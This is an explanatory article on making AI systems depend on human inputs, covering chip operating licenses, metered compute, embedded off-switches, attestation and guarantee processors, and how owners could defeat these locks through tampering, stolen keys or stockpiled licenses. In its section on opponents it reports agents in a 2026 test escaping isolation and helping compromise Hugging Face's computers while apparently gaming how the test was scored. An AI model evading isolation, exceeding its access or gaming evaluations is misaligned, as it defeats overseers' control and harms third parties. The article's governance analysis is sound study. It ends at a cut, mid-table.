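# Making AI Systems Depend on Human Inputs as a Safety Mechanism

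## What it means to make an AI system depend on people

In AI safety, engineered dependence means designing an AI system or its hardware to need an input that people supply. The system works normally until people stop supplying the input, then halts, slows down or loses access to something it needs. Advocates want this dependence to let people stop or limit a system even when other controls have failed, for instance after smugglers have moved AI chips abroad or developers have lost control of a system.

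The plainest example is an AI chip that halts when its license runs out. AI chips are the specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version in which a regulator issues an operating license, a small file that allows one particular chip to do a fixed amount of work. The paper's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's operations. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in a little under six days. The chip counts down as it works, and at zero it halts and checks for another license. If there is none, it stays halted. The regulator can therefore stop a chip by issuing no more licenses, without having to reach the chip or even know where it is.

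Paid licenses for hardware already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have. The safety proposals would use the same kind of lock for a different purpose, against owners who may badly want to remove it.

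### The five parts

Every arrangement of this kind has five parts. The first is the input, such as a license file, a key or a regular signal. The second is the key holder, the person or body that can grant or withhold the input. The third is a component that checks whether the input has arrived, and the fourth is the consequence if it has not. The fifth is the delay before a key holder's decision to withhold the input takes effect on the system. In Petrie's chip, the input is the license, the key holder is the regulator, the chip's own low-level software does the checking, the consequence is a complete halt, and the delay is whatever remains on the current license.

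O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing mechanism more narrowly, into the license, a meter that tracks usage, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip. This division covers what happens on the chip but leaves out who issues the license and how long a refusal takes to have an effect. Much of the political argument is about those two issues.

Each part can change while the others stay the same. The consequence may be a shutdown, reduced capacity, or the loss of a single function such as memory transfer. The key holder may be almost anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor, a "guarantee processor", beside the AI chip to enforce rules on it. The power to set those rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. If the chip's owner holds the key, the lock may deter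 thieves, but it cannot restrain the owner.

Five forms of dependence recur in the literature, and they fill in the scheme differently.

| Form | Input | Usual key holder | What checks | If the input is missing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring license | Signed permission for a period of time | Regulator, manufacturer or several states | The chip | Chip halts or slows | Rest of the license period |
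| Metered compute | Signed allowance of work | The same | A counter on the chip | Chip halts or slows at zero | Shorter the harder the chip works |
| Human-supplied key | Approval of one action, such as a large training run | One or more authorities | The chip or its guarantee processor | The action does not start | None |
| Dead-man switch | A person's regular signal | Operator or supervisor | A timer | System stops or falls back to a safe state | Interval allowed between signals |
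| Attestation | A person's acceptance of the chip's signed report | Whoever reads the report | A reviewer elsewhere | Nothing, unless a renewal depends on it | Until the next renewal |

The rows of the table overlap. Petrie's chip, for example, combines a license with a meter. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design with thousands of small circuits spread across a chip. It calls this design a "deadman's switch" because each circuit disables its part of the chip unless it has recently received authorization. Attestation fits the table least well because it only produces a report, which doesn't stop anything by itself.

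### A permission that lapses and a command to stop

A system with a kill switch, by contrast, runs until somebody sends a command to stop it. Lawmakers mostly think in terms of kill switches. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

A stop command needs someone to notice the danger, decide to act and get the command through. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. His clothing tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The case concerns human hesitation, not AI, but it shows one weakness of a stop command,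 which is that the machine keeps running if nobody acts.

If an AI system's permission to run lapses unless people renew it, the system stops when they do nothing. Process plants often follow the same principle. Perez describes safety systems in which a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a predefined safe state.

Deliberate obstruction gives Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors a further reason to prefer the lapse. The chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip, so an owner who wants to keep computing can block a stop signal, and the chip cannot tell a blocked signal from one that was never sent. Under a license, blocking messages doesn't help the owner, because it also blocks renewals, which the owner cannot forge. Petrie and colleagues call a time-limited license the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Petrie makes the same case in a paper on embedded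 off-switches for chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and without an internet connection, because an "off" signal could not be relied on to reach them.

One drawback of relying on a license to lapse is the delay, because in these designs the key holder can refuse the next license but has no dependable way to recall the current one. This delay explains an apparent contradiction between two groups of proponents. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states that licensing does not imply "an at-will remote shutdown capability". Petrie and colleagues describe a license that a chip needs for any use at all as "effectively a remote off-switch". Which description fits better depends on how soon the license expires. One that expires every hour comes close to a kill switch,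 but one with three months left is of little use in an emergency.

With short license periods, however, a lost connection to the key holder can soon disable honest users' chips as well as unlawful ones. Petrie therefore suggests license periods of days, to leave time for repairs, and several well-separated backups of the signing keys, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

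Halting is not always safe, either. Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can release pressure and heat that the running process keeps in check, so operators must shut it down in a set order. An AI system that controls physical equipment could pose the same problem. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) describes a less abrupt option for the chip itself, in which a device without a current license could fall back to a baseline set of permitted computations. This protects users from a key holder who unreasonably refuses a license, although any mistake in the baseline would be hard to correct later.

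### Signatures, firmware and identity

The claim that an owner cannot forge a renewal depends on digital signatures. The key holder generates two linked numbers, a private key that turns a message into a signature and a public key that lets anyone check the signature against the message. The public key cannot practically be used to produce new signatures. If an owner edits the allowance in a license, the signature no longer matches and the chip rejects the file.

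A chip that checks signatures in this way needs to store only the public key, so its owner can't extract the private key from it. The key holder keeps the private key, and anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licenses. To reduce this risk, Petrie (2024) suggests having several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two thirds, sign each license.

A signature proves who issued a license, but an exact copy of the license has the same signature. Each license therefore specifies the chip it is for, and each chip has a device ID that is very hard to alter. Licenses are also numbered, and each chip records the numbers it has used, so a license works only once and on only one chip.

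In the 2024 design, the chip's firmware carries out these checks. Firmware is the low-level software that controls the chip, and the manufacturer supplies it. If owners could install their own firmware, they could remove the checks. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on software updates for small devices, explains that each stage of start-up verifies a signature on the next stage before launching it, beginning from code that the manufacturer has fixed in the device. The chip then runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Manufacturers can add rollback protection, which makes the chip refuse firmware with a version number lower than the one stored in its protected memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, value both protections because they make firmware much harder to replace than ordinary software.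 They add that secure boot does not fully resist physical attack.

*ASSURED* also describes authenticated boot, a less restrictive mechanism that lets any software run but keeps a protected record of what ran. Attestation builds on such records. The chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity, software or state, and someone elsewhere checks it. Unlike a license, which the chip receives already signed, attestation requires the chip to hold a secret worth stealing. Petrie and Aarne show how attestation can also restrict a chip's use, by having the key holder renew a license only after auditors have received evidence that the chip's recent use followed the rules.

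### Two opponents

O'Gara and colleagues observe that the attacker may be the device's own user, whereas most security engineering protects the user from outsiders. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier report from the same think tank, CNAS, sorts these attackers by how far they will go. "Minimally adversarial" attackers spend little and fear discovery, "covertly adversarial" ones spend heavily but still hide, and "openly adversarial" ones do not care who finds out. Petrie's embedded design is meant mainly to resist a clandestine project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and Petrie treats a state working in the open as the harder case. These attackers have physical possession of the chips and can work on them for as long as they like. CNAS concedes that commercial chip security does not typically aim to withstand well-resourced attackers in that position.

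The other possible opponent is the AI system. Perez writes that a train "resists stopping only through momentum", whereas a capable AI agent can work out how the mechanism meant to halt it operates and act against it. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as code and web access, under little supervision. Perez's main example comes from July 2026. During an OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them helped compromise the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is good evidence that present systems can get past barriers their developers thought adequate, but weaker evidence that they would resist shutdown, since the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

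Protection that works against human attackers may not work against an AI system, and vice versa. An AI system usually has no laboratory for taking a chip apart, but it may have access to networks, other software and the people who hold the keys. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how to secure an off-switch against human hackers and also against a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, that uses the switch to shut down other AI systems. Hardware proposals have so far focused on human attackers. Petrie's 2025 paper lists loss of control among the dangers that justify an off-switch, but the attackers it defines are a well-funded private group and a nation state.

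### Ordinary dependence

AI systems already depend on people for electricity, repairs, new chips and the money to pay for all three. The supply of chips is especially narrow. O'Gara and colleagues point to TSMC in manufacturing, Nvidia in design and ASML in production equipment, and estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Nobody arranged this dependence as a safeguard. It has no designated key holder or set delay, and withholding an input usually affects far more than the intended target.

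Control over access to a model can be just as blunt. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This worked because the company controlled the models and obeyed the order. A system spread over many machines is harder to shut down, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that there is no single plug to pull.

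Engineered dependence relies on ordinary dependence. A few countries could agree to put a lock in all of the most advanced chips only because a few firms in those countries make them. But the two kinds of dependence can end in different ways. Ordinary dependence weakens as machines take over the work that people now do for them. Engineered dependence can survive that change, at least in principle, but it can also end suddenly if the people in charge decide to remove it.

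### Where the sides part

Proponents of building a stopping mechanism into chips see hardware as the only ingredient of AI that can't be copied and sent electronically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) takes this view furthest, proposing a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits inside chips with tracking and regulation to make dangerous training runs technically infeasible as well as illegal. CNAS has the more modest aim of enforcing export controls with less harm to trade.

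Others would build the stopping mechanism into running systems, where it can act within minutes and on a single agent. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It also reports that the software firm MuleSoft sells a switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work.

A third camp opposes building such locks into chips at all. They argue that whoever controls the licenses gains power over everyone who uses the chips, and becomes a target for anyone who wants that power. The usual cautionary example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen in. It drew fierce criticism and never came into wide use. O'Gara and colleagues take this precedent seriously, though they favour research on chip mechanisms.

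Other sceptics doubt that withholding human inputs would stop an AI system. They argue that today's chip security is too weak to resist a determined owner. They also point to AI systems whose activity is so dispersed that, as Perez argues, stopping it in one place may leave it running in another.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether the locks can withstand an owner who wants to remove them. The second is whether they would stop an autonomous AI system, which may never need to touch the hardware. The third is whether companies and governments will keep the locks in place once the locks start to cost them money, interrupt their work and make them lose ground to rivals.

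## The case for chips that stop without a renewed license

The argument for operating licenses starts from the fact that large AI systems need hardware, which developers cannot copy as they copy data or training methods. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists three properties that make computing power, or compute, feasible to govern. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller or government can supply to one user and withhold from another. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their use.

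Operating licenses use the last two properties together by letting a key holder ration a chip's work. An ordinary export control takes effect once, when the chip is sold, while a license would extend that control through the rest of the chip's working life.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such a regime need not affect many people. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, and GPT-4 used roughly a million times as much as the first GPT model, from 2018. Only a handful of developers work at that scale, with clusters that can exceed 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the data-centre chip that most of these proposals use as their example. Regulators could focus on those developers and leave startups and university laboratories alone.

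Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes two trends that have weakened the premise. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and startups have trained mid-sized models on machines spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. Spreading out the machines is a bigger problem for inspectors looking for large data centres than for licensing, because a licensed chip needs its license wherever it is. The falling need for compute affects licensing directly, because the same yearly allowance permits more capable systems over time.

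### From export controls to a pause

The proposal developed in response to smuggling. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in January 2024 CNAS published a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers on the problems with that approach. To work, export controls must cover many countries and products, which costs American firms sales and may push buyers towards other suppliers. Even then, the controls are hard to enforce. A license inside the chip would let the government allow more exports and still cut off a buyer who broke the terms.

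The report sketches a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had its own current license. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The first check would also mean that when engineers fixed a flaw in the mechanism, owners would have to install the fix to keep using their chips.

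CNAS points out that companies already sell much of the necessary technology. iPhones block unauthorized applications, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These examples are good evidence that very large numbers of chips can enforce rules, but weaker evidence that they can do so against an unwilling owner, because Google owns the chips it checks and wants the check to succeed.

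Ten days after the CNAS report, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published a longer paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions to "exempt" chips from two export-control categories, so that a chip with a suitable lock could go to customers who would otherwise get none. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper discusses two mechanisms for limiting the use of American-designed chips. One is licensing, and the other would restrict fast communication to a fixed group of approved chips so that owners could not assemble them into larger clusters.

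O'Gara, Kulp and their co-authors extended the case for licensing beyond trade in a paper that came out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They present licensing as a way for rival developers and countries to trust one another's promises, since each would have less reason to race if it knew that the other's chips would stop if the other broke an agreement. They also argue that researchers should prepare the tools before anyone has decided to use them, because new hardware takes years to reach the market. CNAS argues much the same for chips that carry the mechanism but leave it idle. This position is attractive to people unsure how dangerous AI will become, but it would put the mechanism into every advanced chip before governments had settled who could operate it.

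Al Ramiah and colleagues want to use license-locked chips to enforce a worldwide halt to the largest training runs. A regulator or treaty body would issue each chip a budget of operations, and would stop approving new budgets to order a pause. The scheme would work even for air-gapped chips, which have no connection to an outside network, because people can carry licenses to them on physical media.

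The mechanism changed little from the first of these papers to the last, but what it was meant to do became much harder. An export-control license has to disable the minority of chips that are diverted, whose owners usually want to stay hidden. A pause would have to bind every large developer at once, including those backed by a government.

### The firmware design, step by step

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) set out to design the simplest license-renewal mechanism that a manufacturer could deliver quickly, if possible as a firmware update.

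When the chip starts, secure boot first confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for a license and tests each of its four parts:

1. The device ID in the license must match the chip.
2. The license number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
3. The allowance must be a reasonable quantity (a negative number, for example, fails).
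4. The signature must match the regulator's public key.

The manufacturer puts the regulator's public key in the firmware file and signs the whole file. If an owner substituted a different key, the manufacturer's signature would no longer be valid and the chip would not start. This arrangement is simple, but it makes the regulator's control depend on the manufacturer's private key as well as the regulator's own.

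If no license passes, the chip reports that it has no valid license and does not compute. If one passes, the firmware records that license's number as used and adds the license's allowance to the meter. When the meter reaches zero and the chip halts, the firmware applies the same tests to any other license in memory, and the chip resumes work if one passes.

To apply for licenses, an owner could simply send the regulator a list of device IDs through a web portal or by email, along with any details the regulator wanted about the owner, the purpose or the location. The regulator would sign the licenses, and the manufacturer could distribute them from its existing servers. Petrie would not let manufacturers decide who gets a license, because a company that refuses licenses to its own customers risks bad publicity.

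The design inconveniences honest owners because a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains on its current license. Saving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner cannot, which existing chips may lack. An owner whose chip restarts one day into a week-long license loses the other six days, and therefore has good reason to want spare licenses.

### How long a refusal takes to stop a chip

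Those spares matter more than the length of any one license. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, the paper's sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

After a regulator stops issuing licenses, every chip will be idle within a week only if none has another license in reserve. Petrie recommends storing several so that a late renewal does not interrupt work. Four unused licenses add about 27 days, so a chip that has just begun a license and has four more in memory can run for 34 days after the regulator's decision.

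A chip with *r* cycles left on its current license and *n* stored licenses of *L* cycles each, running at *f* cycles a second, stops after (*r* + *nL*)/*f* seconds. If the owner has stored more than one license, the stored licenses account for most of that time. A regulator could not tell how fast it could stop a chip in an emergency without knowing how many unused licenses the owner held.

A large cluster can do a lot of training in a month. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each performs half a million operations per cycle, a round figure for a modern data-centre processor at full speed. One license then covers 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations on each chip. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The cluster could reach that level in less than two weeks, using two licenses per chip. Real training runs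 fall well short of full speed, but four stored licenses per chip could still let a developer do much of such a run after the regulator had decided to stop it.

Petrie acknowledges that owners could stockpile licenses in case approvals stop. The proposed remedy is attestation, meaning the regulator could refuse to issue more licenses until the chip provides a signed report showing that it has used the earlier ones. This would limit the reserve to whatever number the regulator thought tolerable. Setting that number is a policy choice, because a lower limit protects better against an emergency but leaves owners more exposed to restarts and administrative delay.

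Existing hardware may favor longer licenses. Many chips contain tiny one-way fuses that can securely record used license numbers, and Petrie guesses that an AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license used up one bit, a chip with 100 bits and a five-year life would need licenses that lasted at least 18 days to avoid running out.

To get around this shortage, the chip can send the regulator a request containing a random number each time it starts, which the regulator signs and returns. The chip then needs no permanent list of used licenses, but it must contact the regulator at every start. Petrie treated this as a fallback in 2024 and made it the main method of the 2025 design.

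### What the chip counts

A license can be measured in clock cycles, elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or the volume of data moved to memory, according to a RAND list that O'Gara and colleagues reproduce. The choice of unit determines what the license restricts.

| Unit | When the allowance falls | What it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Whenever the chip's clock runs | Switching a chip on or off | Reveals little about how much AI work the chip did |
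| Arithmetic operations | With each calculation | Limits that match legal thresholds for training | Regulators need an agreed and secure way to count |
| Elapsed time | Continuously, whether or not the chip is busy | A fixed expiry date | The chip needs a clock that its owner cannot alter |
| Data transfer | When data moves to memory or between chips | Restricting large-scale training in particular | Legitimate large jobs also move a lot of data |

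Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, which makes them easy to write into a regulation. A finer measure would have added needless complexity, since the aim was only to enable or disable a chip. Chips also tend to have several internal clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering with the meter.

A pause on training above a certain size needs something closer to a count of operations, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues define their budgets that way. They concede that a budget for one chip does not limit the total size of a job, so a large training run divided into smaller ones could stay within every individual allowance. They propose combining chip budgets with checks across data centres, and perhaps with license servers that track use across all the chips. The lock on the chip would then no longer enforce the rule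 by itself, and somebody would have to collect and interpret reports about what many chips are doing together.

Limiting licenses by elapsed time helps prevent stockpiling. A license with a fixed end date expires whether or not it is used, so a reserve of old licenses is useless. The drawback is that every chip needs a trustworthy clock, probably with its own protected power source.

### What happens at zero

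Petrie's chip halts completely, while RAND proposed a milder restriction. According to Ansari, a chip whose license had expired would drop to 1% of its computing performance under RAND's proposal, which RAND compared to Intel's existing pay-to-unlock scheme. A training job that normally takes a month would then take more than eight years, and 10,000 chips would do the work of 100.

The two penalties are nearly equivalent for preventing large-scale training, but they differ more for a model that has already been trained. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a large owner whose chips still run at 1% of capacity might keep some copies working. The 1% limit would also let an honest owner who lost a license through a clerical error save data and diagnose the fault, which is impossible on a chip that refuses all computation.

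NVIDIA already sells software with a more gradual penalty than either. The software lets virtual machines share a graphics processor. According to NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, an unlicensed processor starts at full capability and loses performance over time. This gives customers who forgot to renew a chance to notice. It would suit a safety mechanism less well, because the chip could keep doing useful work for a while after its stored licenses ran out.

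### Stolen keys and opened chips

Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licenses. Besides requiring several regulators to sign, Petrie suggests keeping the keys in certified security hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would unlock only one batch. These measures protect the regulator's key better than the manufacturer's, which is just as critical in the firmware design. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a thief or a dishonest employee could use the manufacturer's key to make altered firmware look legitimate.

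The more serious concession, which Petrie states plainly, is that the firmware design is open to physical attack. It adds no hardware protection, and Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its resistance to tampering as low. The defence is that an attack may cost more than it is worth, even if it succeeds, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and each would need expensive equipment and delicate work. Surprise inspections would add the risk of discovery.

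This argument is reasonable for a smuggler or a company trying to save money, but less convincing for a state, which may value the chips far above their price. Ansari accepts that no lock will be perfect and proposes a lower standard for states, modelled on nuclear inspection, under which a state's attack on its own chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find. CNAS had similarly recommended starting with firmware licenses, then moving to chips that show signs of tampering, and only later to chips that resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. Chips that only show signs of tampering do little against a country that has refused to let inspectors in.

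### Thousands of checks instead of one

Embedded off-switches are Petrie's own answer to physical attack. A single lock would give an attacker a single target, so the 2025 design spreads thousands of locks through the chip. Each of these security blocks has its own meter and performs a simple task the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. When the blocks stop, the chip's results become useless.

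An attacker normally has to succeed only once to defeat a computer system's defenses. Petrie argues that this layout shifts the advantage to the defender, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits beside them. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this figure is optimistic. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such small circuits against skilled attackers takes considerably more space than the basic design allows.

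A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a large random number, which the owner passes to the key holder, and the key holder returns a license valid only for that number. Nobody can issue the license before the block produces its number, so an owner cannot stockpile licenses. How long it takes to stop a chip therefore depends on how much work the key holder last approved.

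There would be too many license requests for people to consider each one. One of the paper's calculations assumes a million chips and two licenses per block per day. With a thousand blocks on each chip, that comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can sign at that rate, so in practice a server would approve every request from owners in good standing until someone instructed it otherwise. Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect approvals to be automatic in normal times.

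If a server renews licenses automatically, the chips keep running when people do nothing, and stopping them takes a decision, as with a kill switch. That gives up part of what makes a lapsing license attractive, though a chip will still stop if its owner blocks the server's messages, because the renewals no longer arrive. A key holder could make inaction stop the chips again by having the server's authority expire unless officials renew it every few days, but one missed signature could then halt a great many chips.

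Petrie concedes further drawbacks. Leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and a flaw in the blocks could disable chips that their owners were using lawfully. Operators of air-gapped data centres might object to sending out even the about ten kilobytes of random numbers that a renewal requires, fearing that the channel could carry other data. Outsiders could trust the system only after a detailed investigation of how the manufacturer designed the chips, built them and handled the keys.

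### How much of this exists

The authors' estimates of development time vary with how much security they want.

| Version | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware proof of concept | 3 months | Petrie |
| More robust firmware version | 6 months | Petrie |
| Firmware licensing deployed on chips | Within 12 months, in the best case | Petrie |
| Hardened security module | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading firms | CNAS |
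| Wide enough deployment of hardened chips | A further 4 years | CNAS, as Ansari reports |

The short estimates date from April 2024 and hold only if a manufacturer chooses to do the work or a government requires it. They also rest on limited public information about how AI chips work internally. Petrie thought the task was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some of its processors in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

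Two years later, in April 2026, Ansari sorted the 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. On-chip metering, embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing all fell into the third grade, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rated legal licensing that relies on companies to report their own compute as currently deployable, and cryptographic schemes that require several parties to approve a training run as speculative.

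Many of the components already exist. The H100 has secure boot, a unique key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip, and counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. Adapting the counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari also considers it the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers built the counters to debug software and left them accessible through the firmware. Nvidia designed the H100's other protections to keep cloud customers safe from one another, and RAND found that they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

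Ansari's grades do not directly contradict Petrie's estimate of a year. The survey treats systems that build on existing commercial attestation as near-term, and gives the lower grade only to versions that could resist a hostile state. A manufacturer may well be able to build a basic firmware license for cooperative owners, but the version that a pause would need is much further off. The CNAS figures add up to five and a half to eight years between the start of serious work and sufficiently wide deployment, so even a start in January 2024 would have meant waiting until between mid-2029 and early 2032. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries in about the same length of time, after which a few governments could no longer require the lock in every advanced chip.

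## The case for chips that prove their state and answer to several key holders

An operating license controls only whether a chip runs. A regulator that wants to stop one dangerous training run has to shut down everything else those chips are doing, and the same power would let it switch off a political opponent's chips or a foreign competitor's. Some proponents of hardware controls therefore want chips that check whether their owners are following agreed rules and keep working as long as they are.

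David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, took this idea furthest. Petrie and colleagues describe his vision of a chip that would enforce rules several states had approved, without sending any information back to an authority. Officials would not need to know who owned a chip or where it was.

An essay from IFP, an American think tank, makes a commercial argument for similar hardware. Buyers of used cars distrusted sellers until odometers let sellers prove how far a car had travelled. AI developers have a similar problem because they cannot prove how they trained a model without giving outsiders access to it, so governments must either leave developers unsupervised or look into their private work. Chips that could prove a claim and reveal nothing else would let governments supervise developers without looking into that work.

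### How a chip proves what it is running

The basic tool is attestation, in which a chip proves its state to a verifier, a computer belonging to whoever wants the proof.

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, that it will use only once. This prevents an old report from passing as a new one.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, called a measurement. Different software gives a different fingerprint.
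3. The chip puts the challenge and the measurement into a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's key, and whether anyone has revoked that certificate.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the values it expects from approved software.

A match is good evidence that the chip loaded the approved software, but the chip keeps running even after a mismatch. Some processors already produce such reports as part of confidential computing, a feature that keeps data secret even from the machine's operator. Petrie and Aarne think these reports could give auditors a trustworthy record of how the hardware was used.

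Attestation can stop an AI system from running if a chip that fails the check is denied something the system needs. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one example, a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 to protect a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. The model's builder encrypts the weights before giving them to a customer. When the customer's machine starts up, it sends an attestation report to a "key broker", which releases the decryption key only if the report meets the builder's conditions. The broker also seals the key so that only that machine can use it, and only for that launch.

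A key holder could withhold a network connection instead. Petrie and Aarne describe clusters in which chips encrypt everything they send one another. Before a job starts, each chip requests permission from an outside authority to communicate with the others, along with the public keys it needs. If the authority refuses, the chip can still compute alone, but it can't join a large training run. A key holder could also withhold data, since a developer could encrypt a finished model so that only approved devices can read it.

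Such a brake is stronger the more the owner needs what the key holder withholds. OPAQUE's standard protects one company's weights, and a customer whose machine fails the check can load a different model. A developer training a new model already has its own code and data, so losing the network would hurt it much more.

Attestation also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it was made by the chip or by an attacker with a stolen key, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind.

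### A second processor beside the AI chip

FlexHEG would put the verifier inside the hardware. Its designers described it in April 2025 in three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, called an interlock, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can monitor the chip even if nobody outside the manufacturer understands the chip's internal workings. The guarantee processor's design would be simple enough to publish in full, so that rival governments could examine it and compare it with chips picked at random.

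This arrangement could limit the total size of a training run, which license budgets for single chips cannot do. The guarantee processors would attach a signed receipt to each result, stating how much computing produced it. If three chips contributed 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to a model, their processors could combine the receipts into one statement that the developer used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An auditor would learn only that the model was under the limit.

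Adding up the totals would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip adds the 3,000 operations attached to the returned result to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, that list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such clusters already exchange.

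Signatories could change the rules through software updates, so they would not have to foresee in 2025 what might be dangerous in 2030. But a guarantee processor can only enforce rules about things it can observe. If a model searches a computer system for security flaws, the calculation may be the same whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Sealing the chip

The design needs an enclosure because an owner who could detach the guarantee processor would be free of the rules. The simpler kind is tamper-evident, meaning a break-in leaves traces that inspectors can find. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring for this purpose within one to three years.

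A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion as it happens. The device then erases its secret keys, and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely and use it as a kill switch.

Sealed boxes are hard to use in data centres. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. The hardware also fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Technicians could not replace a faulty part in a sealed unit without setting off the alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in some spare chips, but a larger enclosure also gives an attacker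 more chips from a single break-in.

In April 2025 only four devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the top rating under FIPS-140, an American standard for hardware that stores cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne think a national government could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though they cannot say what it would cost per device. Even a high cost would do little to deter someone stealing a model, who may need to open only one enclosure.

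### From firmware to custom chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions, and the more secure ones take longer.

| Option | What changes | Estimated time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the processors that manage the AI chips | The quickest, along with firmware | Records use but cannot prevent violations |
| Firmware | Low-level code on existing chips | 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly | Relies on the limited physical security of existing chips |
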